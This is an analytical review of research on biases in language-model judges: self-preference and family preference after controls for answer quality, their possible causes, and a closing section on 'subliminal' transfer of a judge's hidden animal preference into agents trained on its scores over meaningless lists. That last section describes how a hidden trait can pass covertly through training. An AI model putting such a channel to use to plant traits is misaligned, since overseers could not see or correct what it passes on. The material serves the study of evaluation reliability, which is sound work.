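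Liu then repeated the analysis with the sixty individual answers. The correlation fell to 0.219 and was no longer statistically significant, and Liu concludes that the evidence doesn't support an explanation based on format alone. But weights belong to strategies, not individual answers. All ten "step by step" answers share the same weight of 48.4 percent, even though their lengths range from 45 to 2,509 characters. Variation within a strategy therefore lowers the correlation without explaining why one strategy gained more weight than another. Comparing the six strategies addresses that question more directly, although the sample is small. If length and weight were unrelated, a correlation as strong as the one across strategies, in either direction, would occur about 3 percent of the time.

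The correlation also can't show that length caused the verdicts. "Step by step" is both the longest strategy and the baseline, and its weight of 48.4 percent may come largely from rounds in which it competed with itself.

A later run listed in *EPC* limited answers to 500 tokens, and γ was still 0.795 with GPT-4o as the judge. This run is a poor test of the effect of length. The limit would have left most answers unchanged, because 500 tokens of English are roughly 2,000 characters and the average "step by step" answer had 1,428. If the judge saw only the first 300 characters, as in *EPC*'s prompt, it also couldn't have seen the difference in length between most answers. To test length directly, researchers would have to give the judge complete answers of similar length, or ask the agent to write short and long versions of the same answer under each strategy.

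### What coin flips would produce

A γ of 1.1 is strong evidence that a judge's preferences spread from one kind of task to another only if a judge with no preferences would produce a much lower value. An agent judged by coin flips still comes to favour whichever strategies win early. Its favourites after text and then visual training would therefore be unrelated to its favourites after visual training alone, and γ would be high.

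The concentration index makes it possible to estimate how high. Let $k_B$ be the index after training on B alone and $k_{A\to B}$ the index after training on A and then B. With eleven strategies, the squared length of a set of weights is $(1+k^2)/11$. If luck alone determines both sets, the average product between them is $1/11$. Putting these into the formula for γ gives approximately

$$\gamma \approx \sqrt{\frac{k_{A\to B}^2+k_B^2}{1+k_B^2}}$$

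In Liu's coin-flip simulations, the index averaged 0.716. If both sets of weights have that index, γ is about 0.82. The extra thirty rounds of training on A should increase the concentration and push γ higher. Liu reported an index of 1.464 for GPT-4o, for which the formula gives 1.17. GPT-4o's average in May was 1.176.

I wouldn't put much weight on such a close match, since the index of 1.464 comes from a single run of sixteen rounds. But it suggests that GPT-4o's γ is about what we should expect if early luck decided which strategies the agent favoured. A judge with a strong and consistent preference would draw both agents towards the same strategy, and γ would be lower. According to *EPC*, values above 0.5 mean that the judge's preferences significantly influence the agent across kinds of task, but by this estimate a judge that chose at random would also score well above 0.5.

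Liu did test coin flips in the network experiment, where agents had five strategies and twenty rounds. The coefficient there measures how far an agent's weights move from their earlier values, so its size isn't comparable with the figures above. It averaged 0.202 when copies of DeepSeek-chat judged one another and 0.134 for coin flips. It averaged 0.149 when the judges came from different families and 0.169 for a second set of coin flips. Neither difference was statistically significant, with only six pairs of agents in each group. Liu acknowledges that the individual coefficients can't be cleanly separated from random drift.

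Liu argues that the difference reappears when the six coefficients are combined into a measure for the whole network, which was 1.19 for coin flips and 1.296 for judges from different families. However, six equal coefficients of 0.169 would give about 1.34, more than the judges' 1.296. Uneven coefficients can lower the result, so 1.19 is possible, but the difference may depend on the particular set of coin flips used.

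Liu proposes correcting each measured coefficient by subtracting the coin-flip average. For the judges from different families, this would give −0.02, but a distance can't be negative. Random and real influences don't add up this way, since a consistent judge can leave an agent's weights closer together than chance would. A better approach would be to run a coin-flip judge through the full four-phase experiment many times and see where each real judge falls within the range of results. *EPC*'s test software already includes a coin-flip judge, so this would require no calls to a judge model.

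## Whether self-preference survives controls for answer quality

A judge that chooses at random can look biased towards its own answers. Suppose a model gets a question wrong, another model gets it right, and the first model then judges the two answers without knowing which is correct. It will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, and a researcher who counts only those verdicts will see a lot of apparent self-preference. A strong model may also choose its own answer because it is better. The case against self-judging depends on how much self-preference remains after researchers rule out both explanations.

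### Tasks with checkable answers

Answer quality is easiest to control for when a program can check which answer is correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair presented in both orders. The main analysis covers comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

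A judge's verdict for its own answer is legitimate if that answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model, chose its own answer in mathematics, the verdict was legitimate 96.6 percent of the time, and this share generally rose with a model's accuracy. Harmful self-preference is how often a judge chooses its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. This rate also tended to rise with accuracy. In such cases, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent in general knowledge.

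These figures are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 such comparisons, and the judge chooses it in all 95 and in four of the five where it is wrong. Then 96 percent of its verdicts for itself (95 of 99) are legitimate, but its harmful self-preference is 80 percent (four of five). The harmful verdicts are few, but they endorse the mistakes that a self-improving agent still has to correct.

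The mistakes may have been hard to spot, and the judge might have accepted them from anyone. So 86 percent, though far above chance, doesn't yet show that the judge favours itself.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this possibility. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, and replaced the judge's answer with one by a third model that was also worse than the reference. If $s(o)$ is the probability that the judge votes for answer $o$ over the reference answer, self-preference is

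$$\Delta s = s(o_{\text{own}}) - s(o_{\text{other}})$$

A judge that guesses gives both answers 50 percent, so the difference is zero. Only extra support for its own mistake counts.

The researchers reran the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. The paper lists 54 findings from the earlier studies, each for one model on one set of tasks, and reports that 28 of them (51 percent) remain statistically significant.

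The paper also attributes 89.6 percent of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, which leaves 10.4 percent. (The abstract's wording could suggest that 89.6 percent survives.) That average combines widely varying results. Some models supported another model's mistake more than their own, and these negative values cancel out self-preference elsewhere. In the 28 cases that remain significant, judges gave their own mistakes about 10 percentage points more support on average, with a range from 1 to 23.

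After the control, only two of eleven judges still showed a significant effect in mathematics, compared with seven in general knowledge and seven in programming. On the general-knowledge questions, the extra support still grew steadily with model size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. Stronger Qwen models therefore favor their own wrong answers more, but for the 72B model the effect is only about a third of the estimate without the control.

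On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, by contrast, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both gave the substitutes about 20 points more support than their own summaries. This casts doubt on a well-known finding, but the control for quality is weak. Roytburg and colleagues required only that both summaries be worse than the same reference, so one could be slightly worse and the other much worse. Some of the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries also came from much newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3.

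### Why small judges seem more biased

A different team, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), found less self-preference in larger models in *Beyond the Surface*, which seems to contradict the results above. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel of three outside models gives them in the same comparisons.

The panel can show that a model's apparent self-preference is not real. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3 percent, which was higher than the 50.0 percent Llama gave Qwen but lower than the panel's 54.5 percent. Judged against the panel, Qwen had slightly underrated itself.

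By this measure, Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B by only 2.1. But a tiny model loses most comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, so it would appear heavily biased even if it only guessed. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the same answers with their substitutes, and the order reversed:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Support for its own worse answers | Extra support compared with another model's worse answers |
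|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges were almost certainly guessing. The larger ones supported their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of that support was specific to their own answers, over half for the 32B judge. Some of this could still reflect a difference in quality. Judges and their substitutes had similar win rates overall, but a large model's worse answers may have come closer to winning than its substitute's answers did.

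Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference in the experiments with checkable answers, especially in models trained to reason at length. But the benefit was inconsistent with the substitutes as a baseline, and Qwen models sometimes favoured themselves more after reasoning.

### Equal scores and human scores

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for answer quality on open-ended tasks by using only pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 requests on a scale from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. A model's bias is how often it chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given answer in both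 orders when two other models had written the pair.

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers in 74.1 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3 percent, against a baseline of 42.2 percent. Seven models did not meet a basic standard for telling clearly better answers from worse ones. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three favoured neither by that much.

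The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, twice the margin for calling two answers equal, so many of the pairs probably weren't equal. Yang and colleagues designed the baseline to remove the effect of a judge's general style preferences, but it doesn't depend on them. It counts every pair in both directions, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. If most judges preferred LongCat-Flash-Chat's style, the model's own preference for it would still count as self-preference.

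Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, controlled for quality with human scores instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers, and three trained annotators scored each answer on the same criteria. The core of their regression for the score that judge $j$ gives an answer by model $m$ is

$$\text{score} = \delta_j + \beta_j\,(\text{human score}) + \gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[m=j] + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[m \text{ is a relative of } j]$$

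Here $\delta_j$ measures how lenient or strict judge $j$ is, $\beta_j$ how closely it follows the human scores, $\gamma_j$ its self-preference, and $\lambda$ its family's preference for related models.

Self-preference was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, especially when it judged whether its own answers were faithful to the input. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1. A shift of that size could still change the ranking of two models with scores as close as those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

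Because human scores are noisy, a regression on them corrects too little for quality, which would make strong models look biased toward themselves and weak ones biased against themselves. The results roughly fit this pattern. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still showed self-preference when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from other model families, and when they left out the two weakest models.

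### One answer, several judges

Another approach needs no separate measure of quality. If several judges assess the same answer, its overall quality can't explain why one of them likes it more than the others do. *Who Judges Matters*, which found family preference in all four families it tested, uses this approach. The families were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. There are six ways to pair four families, and a judge from each family compared every pair on 194 prompts in both orders, which makes

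$$194 \times 6 \times 2 \times 4 = 9{,}312 \text{ judgements}$$

No model judged its own text, so the results concern only family preference. The winner of each comparison received one point, but if the verdict changed with the order of presentation, each side received half a point. A family's support from a judge is the average of the points it received from that judge.

The results for Qwen and Yi show why the choice of comparison matters:

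| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's average support for the other three families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Difference within one judge | 0.160 | −0.004 |
| Average support for the family from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Difference across judges | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each rated their own family's answers higher than the other judges did, and by the same amount. Looking only at how each judge rated the four families makes the Qwen judge seem heavily biased and the Yi judge seem fair, because Qwen had the strongest answers in the panel and Yi the weakest, and the other judges also rated them that way.

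The algebra is short. Write the support that judge $j$ gives family $c$ as $0.5 + b_c + g_{jc}$, where $b_c$ is the quality of the family's answers as the panel sees it and $g_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. Each comparison shares out one point, so whatever a judge gives one family above 0.5, it takes from the other three. For a judge of family $f$, the two differences are then

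$$\text{within one judge: } \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + g_{ff}) \qquad\qquad \text{across judges: } \tfrac{4}{3}\,g_{ff}$$

The second measure removes the effect of answer quality. Quality had raised Qwen's apparent bias by 0.084 and lowered Yi's by 0.080. Across all four families, the naive within-judge figure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality, so it mostly measured which family wrote the best answers.

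The average lift across judges was 6.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Judges gave their own family 55.1 percent on average, while the other judges gave that family 48.3 percent. The second figure is below 50 because the other judges favoured their own families, so an average judge departed from an even split by only about 5 points. However, 55 percent of verdicts changed when the order did, and counting these as draws may hide some real preference. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points, although this subset overrepresents the steadier judges.

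As a further check on quality, two annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. Adding the human verdict to a statistical model of the judges' choices raised the family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. If better answers explained the family preference, the coefficient should have fallen. The annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, so this check could miss small differences in quality.

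Controlling for text likelihood, the probability that the judge's own model assigns to an answer's wording, made a much bigger difference. The family coefficient fell by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained significant. This doesn't mean that familiar wording causes 61 percent of the preference, because coefficients in this kind of model can change for purely mathematical reasons, and the study measured likelihood only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

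Comparing judges controls only for differences in quality that all the judges detect. If a Qwen judge scores Qwen's answers higher because of real strengths that the other judges miss, the comparison counts the difference in scores as family preference.

### Newer models and answers without wording

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same idea to self-preference in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including some whose answers ranked near the bottom. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the scoring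 criteria, and fell by only 0.09 places when they revealed the models' names. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Self-preference disappeared in an experiment where the judges had no model-written text to assess. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and characters, and then rate one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

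Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

That figure leaves out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Including them made self-preference 0.18 points and statistically significant. Such judges can create a false effect, because a judge that scores everything highly will also overrate its own weak selections. When the researchers kept all ten judges but allowed self-preference to differ between them, the average effect was again not significant.

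Labels had a clearer effect. Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model", no matter who had made it. All ten judges showed this effect. A self-improvement loop that tells the judge it is reviewing its own work could therefore introduce a bias that a blind comparison would avoid.

### Corrections to a model's own draft

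Self-preference could also make an agent reject valid corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as answering entirely in capital letters. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with an edit that the program confirmed fixed it. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

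Four models wrote 85 drafts and rejected 15.3 percent of the fixes to their own drafts, while fresh models rejected 20.4 percent. The difference was −5.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so the models that wrote the drafts were no more resistant than the fresh models. Of their 39 reasons for rejecting a fix, 38 were about a flaw in the edit, such as a spoiled rhyme scheme in a limerick, and one was a plain preference for the original.

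Taken at face value, the interval leaves little room for authors to be more resistant than fresh readers, but the result depends on which model plays the fresh reader. Authors from all four families rejected between 14 and 18 percent of fixes, while the fresh models' rate ranged from 9 to 44 percent depending on whose drafts they were reading. An author therefore looks less resistant when compared with a strict fresh model. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. They also chose mid-tier models, such as GPT-4o-mini, because the strongest ones rarely break these instructions.

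### The size of what remains

The strongest results for self-preference and family preference are easier to compare as head-to-head win rates. In a ranking of eight, moving up one place means beating one more of seven rivals, so the 1.22 places that Ansari and colleagues found for single answers equal about 17 percentage points. The effect in consultations equals 8 or 9 points, and the family preference in *Who Judges Matters* was 6.7 points. For open-ended text, a bonus of roughly 7 to 17 points seems a reasonable estimate, and there is no sign that it has disappeared in the newer models.

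The bonus mostly disappears in mathematics, and it was absent when judges assessed selections with no wording of their own. It can be larger when a strong model has made a mistake that the model can't easily detect, up to 23 points in the experiments with substitute answers. Results for one judge also can't be assumed to hold for related models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down in the equal-quality test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two newer Claude models in the medical study favoured themselves. The versions and the methods both differ, so either could be the reason.

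In a self-improvement loop, a constant self-preference bonus matters when the judge compares the agent's answers with those from another source, such as a teacher model. The bonus cancels out when the agent writes all the candidates. None of these experiments measured whether a judge favours some of its own answers over others of equal quality.

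## Why related models favour each other: recognition, familiar wording, shared data or shared weights

On open-ended text, judges give their own and related models' answers a bonus of roughly 7 to 17 points, and what developers can do about it depends on the cause. If a judge favours answers that it recognises as its own, they can disguise the author. If it favours wording that it finds familiar, the bias can operate even when the agent writes every candidate, because some of the agent's answers will be more familiar than others. Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

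| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Disguising the author removes the preference |
| Familiar wording | Any text that the judge finds likely gains, whoever wrote it |
| Shared data | Unrelated models favour each other if they trained on the same text |
| Shared weights | Only a judge built on the agent's own model has the effect |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Recognition and familiar wording concern what a judge responds to in an answer, while shared data and shared weights concern how two models came to resemble each other. Evidence for shared data therefore doesn't count against familiar wording.

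### Disguising the author

Panickssery and colleagues found that self-preference rose when they trained models to recognise their own summaries. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made recognition harder instead. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and gave a short argument for each answer. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's in both orders, and the researchers kept only the verdicts that were the same in both. They focused on cases where the judging model's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

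In these cases, judges tended to vote for the answers that they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. This doesn't show that recognition causes the vote, because a judge that believes option B is correct will vote for the answer that chose B and, if asked which answer it wrote, will also pick that one as its best guess.

The synonym experiment is better evidence. When another model replaced two words in a judge's answer with synonyms, the judge recognised the answer as its own less often and chose the competing answer more often when that answer was correct. People rated the original and edited versions of 500 answers as equivalent, so the edits hardly affected quality. The edits also changed judges' verdicts much more when the edited answer was their own than when both answers came from other models. Restyling programs without changing what they did had a similar effect on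 two Llama judges.

Mahbub and Feng tried to conceal authorship better by removing differences in style completely. They had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, but harmful self-preference and self-recognition both increased. They attribute this to "shared belief", meaning that a judge without stylistic cues chooses the answer it agrees with.

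To separate a judge's preference for its own writing from its preference for its own answer, Mahbub and Feng then had the judge write an argument for the competitor's correct option and the competitor write one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when they had written the argument for it, while the two weaker judges became more likely to keep their original wrong answer. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong judges favour their own writing even over their own opinion. But strong models presumably also write better arguments, so a judge that simply picked the better argument would produce much the same pattern.

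The synonym result may not be specific to recognition either. Replacing a model's chosen word with a synonym usually lowers the probability the model assigns to the text, and some methods for detecting machine-written text rely on this. Changing two words could therefore reduce the judge's support by making the answer less familiar, whether or not the judge could identify the author.

### Text that the judge finds likely

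Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity. If a model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model, and a model's own output usually has a low perplexity for that model.

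The familiar-wording explanation comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They measured self-preference in eight models and found a high level in GPT-4. The models rated low-perplexity text more favourably than people did, whether or not the models had written it. On this account, self-preference is a by-product of a general preference for familiar text. The explanation would also apply to related models that write alike. In *Who Judges Matters*, controlling for likelihood reduced the family coefficient by 61 percent.

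Later tests suggest that familiarity explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the outputs that each judge assessed into four groups by perplexity and measured self-preference within each group as a ratio, where 1 means none. In the most familiar group, which had the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical one. Familiar wording could therefore account for nearly all the self-preference on the medical test but not on the programming test. The 1.48 may be too high, because a judge's own outputs could still be the most familiar within that group. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios, which shows how hard it is to separate authorship from familiarity.

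On the programming test, the same study found a ratio of 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. This fits the recognition explanation, though the judge may again have identified the solutions it agreed with.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias, measured how closely a judge's choices follow perplexity when the two answers are in different languages. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so differences in perplexity account for about 9 to 16 percent of the variation in the judge's preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to pick an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese. Comparisons across languages may understate how much wording matters between two English answers, but they show that judges can have strong preferences that familiarity doesn't explain.

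A weak preference for familiar wording could still matter in a self-improvement loop. If a judge recognises all of the agent's answers, recognition gives it no reason to prefer one to another, but familiarity still does. That preference pushes in the same direction every round, towards what the agent already tends to write. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analysed the extreme case, in which likelihood is the whole reward. An ordinary judge's verdict would depend much less on likelihood, and none of these studies trained an agent to find out how much dependence is enough to matter.

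### Learning from the same text

Testing the shared-data explanation requires a judge and an agent that come from different developers but have learned from the same source. Li and colleagues created such pairs in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They chose versions of these "student" models without earlier instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's answers. The three source models then judged the students against one another.

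Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$ against the student of model $j$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$, where $W_{ii}$ is the win rate that model $i$ gives its own student in the same contest. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right)$$

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 62 percent against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 38 percent. The average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's figure is 12 points above it, or 24 percent of the average. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 62 percent, so the score is 24 percent. When the students are evenly matched, as here, each judge's bonus for its own student, in percentage points, is about half the score.

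| Pair of judges | Score with Mistral students | Score with Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

None of the judges was built on Mistral or Qwen, the students' base models, so related models can favour each other without sharing weights. Judges also had difficulty recognising their students' answers, which makes explicit recognition an unlikely cause. The bias grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge, as we would expect if shared data caused it.

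The last row of the table is harder to explain. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each had its own student in the contest, yet they barely disagreed about which student won. They may have similar preferences, perhaps because they learned from similar data, but developers rarely disclose enough to check. All the large scores involve Gemini, so one judge's unusual preferences could explain much of the results.

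Li and colleagues also varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. They tested pairs in which one model had learned from the other (inheritance) and pairs from the same model family, either in the same series or in different series.

| Relationship | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
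| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Inheritance had more than twice the effect of belonging to the same series, and a shared developer alone had very little effect. These figures come from one comparison, between the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, so the sizes may not hold elsewhere. If the order holds, the usual distinction between same-family and cross-family judges predicts bias poorly. An agent trained on the output of another developer's model could get a larger bonus from that model than from an older model in its own family.

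The students probably picked up style. Smaller students had higher scores, and Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn features that recur throughout the training data, such as its format. The effect was also strongest on subjective questions. Chen and colleagues likewise found in *Beyond the Surface* that the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's later training influence self-preference.

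### A preference carried by meaningless lists

Models that share weights usually share data and wording too, so the shared-weights explanation is the hardest to isolate. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to isolating it by removing nearly all meaning from the text. Their agents wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored the lists. Kim and Choi tested whether the agents would come to favour that animal too.

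The experiment builds on subliminal learning, a phenomenon in which a model trains on another model's output and acquires one of its traits, although nothing in the output refers to the trait. In the earlier experiments, the student learned from number sequences or code that the other model had written. Kim and Choi's agents never saw anything that the judge wrote. They trained only on their own lists and the scores, as follows:

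1. The agent, Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B, writes eight lists in response to the same prompt. Lists that contain an animal's name, or break the format, get the lowest score in the group.
2. The judge is the agent's own starting model with a favourite animal. It gets this preference either from a system prompt that begins, for example, "You love elephants", or from fine-tuning on 400 examples.
3. The judge's score for a list is the log-probability that it assigns to the list.
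4. The agent trains on the scores with GRPO for 80 steps, with 256 lists in each.
5. A second agent, with the same starting weights and prompts, trains under a judge that has a different favourite animal.

The second agent is necessary because training shifts an agent's animal preferences for all sorts of reasons. Kim and Choi measured how much more probable one animal's name was than the other's in 40 statements of preference, on a logarithmic scale. They called this the preference margin, $B$. If one judge prefers sloths and the other lemurs, the transfer is half the difference between the two agents' changes in the margin:

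$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\right)$$

In one setting, the average changes were −0.5945 under the sloth judge and −0.7718 under the lemur judge. Both agents moved towards lemurs, but the one with the sloth judge moved less, so $S$ is +0.089. Without the lemur-judge run for comparison, the sloth judge would seem to have pushed its agent towards lemurs.

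Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of two agents, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two combinations in which the agent wrote too few valid lists. Of the remaining 46, they found transfer in 17 at a 5 percent false-discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the positive results), and in one more by their own looser criterion. The agent moved in the direction of the judge's preference in all 18, six of which used only numbers.

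Kim and Choi also tested whether the judges' scores caused the transfer. In two combinations, they gave both agents the average of the two judges' scores, which removed the difference between the judges and nothing else. The agents changed as much as before overall, but the transfer fell from +0.073 to −0.034 in one combination and from +0.089 to +0.004 in the other. Neither lower figure differs significantly from zero.

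### Four stages

Kim and Choi break the process into four stages, any of which can fail:

- **Emission.** The favourite animal has to affect the judge's scores. It did in 45 of the 46 combinations. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal in a prompt also shifted the judge's preference for larger or smaller numbers.
- **Absorption.** The lists that the judge favours have to be ones that push the agent towards the same animal when they become more probable.
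- **Transfer.** These pushes have to add up over 80 steps, while the agent and its lists keep changing.
- **Behaviour.** The change in the margin has to reach the answers that the agent gives.

Absorption matters most for the question of shared weights. For each list $i$, let $d_i$ be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores, and let $k_i$ be how much the agent's preference margin rises when that list becomes more probable. The effect of the first training step is then roughly proportional to

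$$\sum_i d_i k_i$$

Suppose the sloth judge's extra support is +0.1 for one list and −0.1 for another. If $k$ is 2 for the first list and −1 for the second, the products of support and $k$ add up to 0.3, and the agent moves towards sloths. If $k$ is 1 for both, the products add up to zero, and the agent's view of sloths doesn't change, even though the judge's preference is just as strong.

"Preference" also overstates what the judge passes on. When Kim and Choi told judges that they hated an animal, the animal's effect on which numbers the judges preferred stayed largely the same. In three of six combinations, the agent still moved towards the hated animal. Much of the effect seems to come from the animal's name being in the prompt, and less from the judge's attitude to the animal.

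### The same trait from another judge

The comparison used the same agents, lists and animal pairs but swapped the judges, so a Qwen judge scored Llama agents and a Llama judge scored Qwen agents. The judges' favourite animal still affected their scores in 45 of 46 combinations, so emission was no weaker. But the average transfer fell from about +0.016 to +0.002 (95 percent interval −0.001 to +0.005), and no combination met the criterion.

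The difference between the two kinds of judge is less certain than it might appear from the averages. Kim and Choi compare the same combinations and seeds and estimate the difference at 0.010, with an interval well above zero, when they give more precise results more weight. When they weight every combination equally, the estimate is 0.011 and the interval just includes zero.

Total movement, measured by the change in an agent's output probabilities, showed a different pattern. When the judges got their animal from a system prompt, agents that wrote invented words ended up 1.5 to 2 times as far from their starting point under a cross-family judge, and Llama agents that wrote numbers ended up 1.3 to 1.5 times as far. Kim and Choi explain that the other family's judge initially assigns lower probability to the agent's lists, so the agent can gain more by changing them. With fine-tuned judges,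 results were mixed, and agents that wrote invented words moved less under a cross-family judge.

A study that used only a distance measure, such as Liu's coupling coefficient, would therefore often conclude that the outside judge had caused more drift, even though that judge passed on less of its hidden trait. When the agent's own model was the judge instead, its scores correlated almost perfectly with the agent's own likelihoods (0.98 to 1.00), so the training mostly made typical lists more typical.

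The animal preference may therefore also transfer through familiarity. Kim and Choi tested this in one combination by subtracting the starting model's own log-probability from each score, so that a list no longer scored higher just for being generally likely. Transfer fell from +0.089 to +0.043, but all eight pairs of agents still moved in the judge's direction, so general familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

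Belonging to the same family wasn't enough either. Kim and Choi took eight combinations where they had established transfer and replaced the judge with a larger, 8-billion-parameter model from the agent's family. The average fell from +0.041 to −0.007. Some of that fall is to be expected, because they had chosen the combinations for their strong results, but none of the eight met the criterion with the larger judge. The larger judge and the agent's own model favoured different lists.

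Even shared starting weights don't guarantee transfer. In another test, Kim and Choi fine-tuned the agent's own starting model on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and differed only in which one was the favourite. The resulting judges had the intended preference when asked directly. But across three combinations, their average transfer was −0.017, while the original judges had produced positive transfer in all three. Both sets of judges had the same starting weights and favourite animals, but they had acquired the preference from different data.

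These results support a narrower version of the shared-weights explanation. A hidden trait passes most easily from a judge built on the agent's own model, but only if the judge acquired the trait in a way that affects the right lists. This differs from the family preference in ordinary evaluations, where Li and colleagues found that shared text was enough.

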